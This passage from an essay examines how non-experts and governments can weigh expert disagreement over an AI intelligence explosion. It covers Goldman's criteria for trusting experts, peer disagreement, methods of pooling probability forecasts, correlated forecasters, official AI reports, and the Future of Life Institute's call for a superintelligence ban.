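Erdil and Kokotajlo may learn within a few years which of them was right. Anyone who has to choose a career or draft a law before then must decide how much to believe each of them, usually without being able to check their claims about returns to research.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a layperson in this position can have good grounds for trusting one expert over another, or whether such trust is always blind. He considered five kinds of evidence:

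1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
2. the number of other experts who agree with each of them;
3. other people's assessments of their expertise, including formal credentials;
4. their interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Goldman's verdict was "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". The verdict on the Singularity has to be gloomier, because the evidence he trusted most is the hardest to get there.

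He thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence, because a claim that only specialists can assess today may be obvious to everyone later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps predicting eclipses correctly earns the trust of people who know no astronomy. Forecasters of benchmark scores can earn trust in the same way, but nobody has a track record on intelligence explosions.

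This also makes credentials weaker evidence of expertise. Goldman allows us to extend trust from people with proven records to those they train or recommend, but no one has a proven record on this question. He also says that an expert in the strong sense holds many true beliefs about a field's main questions, while an expert in the weak sense need only know the evidence and what others make of it. Thorstad and Davidson are both experts on the intelligence explosion in the weak sense, but we can't yet tell which of them is an expert in the strong sense.

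Evidence of bias helps most when only one side has something to gain. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. In the dispute over the Singularity, both sides have something to gain. Goldman worried more about a bias that runs through a whole field, because colleagues who support each other's views will then share it.

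That leaves the arguments, which are more useful here than in most sciences. A layperson usually can't follow the evidence for a claim in particle physics, but Good's reasoning takes a few sentences, and anyone can see that it depends on each gain leading to another of similar size. Where the details are too technical, Goldman suggests watching how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may show only debating skill, a caution that applies to debates on podcasts.

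An outsider may also be unable to tell a good rebuttal from a confident bad one. Concessions are easier to judge, because an expert who concedes a point to an opponent has already checked it. Chalmers conceded that his argument from evolution was the weaker of two, and some of Thorstad's critics accept that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable. Thorstad grants that research often speeds up at first. A reader who collected only these concessions would have a fair outline of what the two sides now accept.

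### Disagreement between equals

Experts also have to decide how far to trust one another. In a 2007 example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic and equally sober divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident, since neither has any independent reason to think the other made the mistake.

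Adam Elga argued in the same year that you should give the opinion of a "peer", someone as well placed to judge as you are, as much weight as your own. If you favoured your own answer each time, you could conclude after enough disagreements that you were the better judge, without checking who was right.

Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores the evidence the two people started with. If one friend added the bill correctly, the figures on it support her answer, and she has less reason to change her mind than the friend who made a mistake. In 2005 Kelly defended keeping one's original answer in such cases. He later gave a peer's opinion more weight, as one piece of evidence among others. His view seems right about what the evidence supports, but it is hard to apply, because the friend who made the mistake also thinks she added correctly.

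For the Singularity, the harder problem is identifying peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. An engineer at Anthropic has used models that an economist has never seen, but the economist may know far more about how research slowed down in other industries. The two friends could find out who is better at arithmetic by checking old bills, but no intelligence explosion has happened yet, so we can't check which experts are better at predicting one.

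Another difficulty is that opponents can disagree about so many connected questions that each has reasons to think the other a poor judge. Elga noticed this in disputes such as the one over abortion, and experts on the Singularity are in much the same position. Those who disagree about an intelligence explosion often also disagree about whether copies of a researcher are as good as colleagues, how much history can teach us, and who bears the burden of proof. Each can count the other's answers to these questions as further mistakes, and end up regarding only people who agree with them as peers.

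To avoid this, experts can judge each other on matters that don't depend on the dispute, such as whether a person has forecast other things well, describes opponents' arguments accurately, or has ever found a serious error in work by their own side. If an opponent does well on all of these, an expert should move somewhat toward the opponent's view, even if she still thinks it is wrong. A layperson has no position to defend, so if she can't tell which of two experts is better placed to judge, she should start by giving them equal weight. She still needs a way to combine their forecasts.

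### Three ways to combine three forecasts

Suppose three experts put the chance of an intelligence explosion by 2050 at 5, 20 and 80 per cent. Their mean is 35 per cent and their median is 20. A third method, the geometric mean of the odds, starts by turning the probabilities into odds of 1/19, 1/4 and 4. We multiply these and take the cube root,

(1/19 × 1/4 × 4)^(1/3) ≈ 0.375,

then turn the result back into a probability, 0.375/1.375 ≈ 27 per cent.

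The methods differ most in how they treat people with extreme views:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 20%, 80% | 35% | 20% | 27% |
| 5%, 20%, 99% | 41% | 20% | 52% |
| 0.1%, 20%, 80% | 33% | 20% | 9% |

The mean makes sense if one of the three experts understands the matter correctly and we have no idea which. It barely changes when a forecast drops from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, so for unlikely events the highest forecasts largely determine it. Using the median assumes that the order of the forecasts is more informative than their exact size. This limits the influence of cranks and typing errors, but also that of an expert who has excellent reasons for being nearly certain.

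The geometric mean treats extreme numbers as precise estimates. If a forecaster moves from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the odds fall about tenfold, and the method counts that as a large change. This is right if the forecaster has evidence that strong, but wrong if 0.1 per cent was just a way of saying "very unlikely". If even one person answers 0, the group's estimate becomes 0.

An advantage of the geometric mean is that, when there is news, it gives the same result whether the experts revise their forecasts before we combine them or we revise the combined forecast. Suppose something happens that is twice as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. The geometric mean gives 43 per cent either way. The arithmetic mean gives 44 per cent if the experts revise first and 52 per cent if we revise the combined forecast. To remove the difference, we would have to give more weight to the expert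 who had most expected the news.

None of the three methods allows for experts who know different things. Suppose three people start at 10 per cent, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their forecast to 20. All three methods give 20 per cent. But each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 2.25 (from 1/9 to 1/4), so someone who knew all three should have odds of

1/9 × 2.25³ ≈ 1.27,

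or about 56 per cent. If the three had all read the same paper, 20 per cent would be correct. So we can't combine the forecasts properly until we know where they came from.

Sometimes it is better not to combine experts' estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy gives 99.99 per cent, Musk about 20, Amodei 10 to 25 and Hinton 10 to 20. If we use the middle of each range, the median is 19 per cent, the mean is 38 and the geometric mean of the odds gives 76. If Yampolskiy had said 99 per cent instead, the geometric mean would have given 50.

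These people are estimating different things, since "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. LeCun can't be included in the calculation because he says only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". An honest summary would list the estimates and what each person meant by "doom". The same goes for any group that splits into two camps, as AI researchers did over the automation of all jobs.

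### How many opinions a crowd contains

The number of experts who agree can be misleading. Goldman illustrates this with a guru who has many followers, all of whom believe whatever the guru believes. If we already know the guru's opinion, hearing it from the followers tells us nothing new.

The same is true of less devoted followers. Suppose an analyst is 60 per cent likely to predict an intelligence explosion if one is coming and 20 per cent likely if it isn't. Her prediction triples the odds, so it should raise someone's probability of an explosion from 10 per cent to 25. If a colleague repeats her predictions 80 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong, his agreement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.8 = 1, and the probability stays at 25 per cent. But if he checks her work, and would agree 90 per cent of the time when she is right and 45 per cent when she is wrong, his agreement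 doubles the odds and raises the probability to 40 per cent.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle does not always hold. It can fail because followers choose whom to follow. If forty careful people compare several forecasters and all decide to trust the same one, their choice is some evidence that she is good, even if none of them has checked her predicted date.

People who discuss AI timelines rely on one another's views. In October 2022 Sam Clarke asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong whose views on timelines they relied on most, and 91 replied. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, whose report used the computing power that transformative AI might need to estimate when it would arrive. Clarke suspected more deference than the answers showed, since some of the less famous people named probably relied on the famous ones.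 People may also like to say that their views are their own. One person admitted that their apparently independent opinion owed a great deal to dates they had heard from Cotra and Kokotajlo.

The survey was open to anyone who saw it, so it can't show how common the habit is among AI researchers. But it shows how a few people's estimates could reappear as dozens of forecasts. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, also by Clarke, suggests that people admit when they are deferring, for instance by saying they rely on Cotra because "she seems to have thought the most about it". A contributor to the forum page *Broad timelines* goes further and usually gives probabilities close to what he or she would believe without deferring to anybody, to avoid "deference cascades". This helps with a problem that Elga's advice creates. If all experts moved towards their peers' views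 before answering a survey, the survey would find agreement without any new evidence.

A formula shows how much shared sources can matter. Suppose n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and r is the average correlation between any two people's errors. The variance of the group's average error is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance for one person. For m independent forecasters it would be 1/m, so the group is worth

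n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. If r were 0.3 for the 59 safety leaders who gave AGI dates, they would count as

59 / (1 + 58 × 0.3) ≈ 3.2

people. Recruiting more of them would barely help, as a thousand would be worth only 3.3. By contrast, ten forecasters from unconnected fields, with a correlation of 0.05, would be worth about seven. This agrees with Goldman, who held that a small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and more independent.

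The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. Measuring the real one would require many forecasts by the same people with known results, and there are none for AGI dates. Sceptics' errors are surely correlated too, since many superforecasters start from the same kinds of historical frequencies. In practice, someone who has heard from five safety researchers will learn more from one economist of innovation than from a sixth safety researcher, whatever the economist's view.

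### How official reports record disagreement

Governments have asked large panels of scientists to set out what is known about AI and what scientists disagree about. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* with guidance from more than a hundred experts. Its senior advisers include Hinton and Russell, who are among the most worried, but also Acemoglu, Dietterich and Arvind Narayanan. Dietterich had refused to answer the AI Impacts survey, and Narayanan argues that AI is a normal technology.

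The writers didn't ask these people to vote. For the chance that AI will greatly speed up its own development, they give two separate figures from METR's pilot, 20 per cent from the experts and 8 per cent from the superforecasters. They then list open questions, such as how much human oversight automated research would need and whether slow experiments would hold it back. For the years to 2030, they give four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, each with a precedent. AI progress could stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960. It could also slow down like the discovery of antibiotics, continue like the improvement of computer chips, or accelerate like DNA sequencing.

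Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and give none of them a probability. This avoids false precision, but "plausible" can describe both a 3 per cent chance and a 60 per cent chance, and a minister with a limited budget can't prepare equally for everything. Even the fastest scenario ends with AI about as capable as a human working remotely, which is where the dispute over the Singularity begins.

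In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI with a mandate to document both consensus and disagreement. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (Euronews, 2026). The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared in July, and a full report is due in 2027, according to a press release (United Nations, 2026).

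The panel's members declare their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning that they were not unanimous. They don't have to endorse every point, but a reader can't find out who rejected what. They describe the disagreement about economics well. They compare forecasts of less than 1 per cent extra productivity over ten years with a scenario in which output rises tenfold and wages collapse, and they trace much of the difference to assumptions about adoption and new kinds of work.

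They are less careful about the Singularity, and give little sign that experts disagree about it. They present "self-improving systems" as where the field is ultimately heading, and list "exponential acceleration of the technology" as a long-term development, with no date, probability or opposing view. Elsewhere they mention that "some forecasters" expect AI-written code to speed up progress. Their examples of questions that science can't yet answer include AI's effects on jobs and the environment, but not whether AI will accelerate its own development.

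The two documents are also less independent than they look. Bengio chairs one group and co-chairs the other, two more members of the UN panel advised the *International AI Safety Report*, and the UN panel cites that report many times. Where the two documents agree, they should count for more than a single source but less than two independent ones.

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke thinks the panel will be useful only if it balances independence, expertise and political legitimacy. The American vote against the panel shows how difficult that will be. The panel is supposed to record any consensus, and the US government would matter more than any other in acting on it because, by the panel's own figures, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

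### Consensus as a condition for lifting a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports lifting it and there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. Tens of thousands of people have signed the statement. The full wording is in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

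The required consensus is about safety, so scientists could agree that superintelligence is coming, or that it isn't, without meeting the condition. The statement is a single sentence and doesn't specify which scientists count, how many must agree or who will ask them, and these details would decide the outcome. A poll of machine-learning researchers and a poll of AI safety researchers could easily give different answers, and a rule that required 95 per cent agreement would let a small minority keep the ban in place for ever.

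Whether superintelligence is banned or allowed by default matters even more. Suppose that 60 of 100 scientists think it can be built safely, 40 think it can't, and a consensus requires 90. Nobody may build it if it is banned until there is a consensus that it is safe, but anybody may if it is allowed until there is a consensus that it is dangerous. The scientists' opinions are the same in both cases, so the lack of consensus can't justify either policy without a separate argument for its default.

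Those who signed can defend theirs by pointing out that a mistake could be irreversible. We also expect a company to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, rather than allowing sales until there is a consensus that it is harmful. But a company can test a drug on a few thousand volunteers, and nobody can run a small trial of superintelligence. Evidence of safety would have to come from weaker systems, and critics could always object that a stronger one might behave differently. Unless its supporters explain what evidence would satisfy them, the condition may amount to a permanent ban, which some of them would no doubt welcome.

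### Acting before the experts agree

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious danger.

The case for acting early starts from the possibility that experts might agree about an intelligence explosion only once one is under way. UN secretary-general António Guterres told governments "do not wait" when he launched the UN panel's findings (Global Issues, *‘The science is here’*, 2026).

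Governments may also need less agreement among experts than they think. Suppose an AI disaster would cost a country $100 billion and some precaution would halve the damage. The precaution is worth $50 billion multiplied by the probability of the disaster. If it costs $1 billion, it is worth buying whenever that probability is above 2 per cent. Experts who put the probability at 5, 20 and 80 per cent should all support it, so the government doesn't need to decide which of them is right.

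If the precaution costs $15 billion, it is worth taking only if the probability of disaster is above 30 per cent. At that price the experts disagree about what to do, and the answer also depends on how we combine their forecasts. The mean of 35 per cent is above the threshold, while the median of 20 and the geometric mean of 27 are below it. Cheap measures, such as making companies report serious incidents, are therefore much easier to justify without a consensus than a worldwide ban. This reasoning assumes that we can put a price on the disaster, which is very hard to do for human extinction.

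One argument against acting early is that the harms are more certain than the benefits. A long ban could delay new medicines, and people those medicines would have saved would die. If only some countries obey the ban, development may move to the others. Early rules can also cover the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues estimate that by 2030 developers might need 10 to 100 times less computing power to match a given model, if methods keep improving at the fastest rate that current estimates allow. A law that applied only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power would then miss equally dangerous models trained with less.

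These objections are strong against expensive measures that are hard to reverse, but weak against measures that produce evidence, such as independent testing. If a government does nothing until experts agree, they may never agree, because the companies that hold the measurements needed to settle the dispute have no duty to publish them.

Both sides can exploit the lack of a consensus. A company that wants no regulation can say the science isn't settled. Tobacco companies did this for decades, and an executive at one wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". Campaigners for a ban can use the same disagreement to argue that nobody has shown superintelligence to be safe. Whichever policy applies while experts disagree, the side that benefits from it has a reason to keep the dispute going and needs only a few credible dissenters to do so.

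This is harder to do if people say in advance what would change the policy. A government could announce, for example, that any company must get outside approval for further training if its AI research runs at three times its earlier pace for a year without a matching rise in computing power. Erdil and Kokotajlo could both accept such a rule now. Erdil would expect it to have no effect for years, and Kokotajlo would expect it to apply soon. They would still have to agree on who measures the pace, and the company would have to give that person access.
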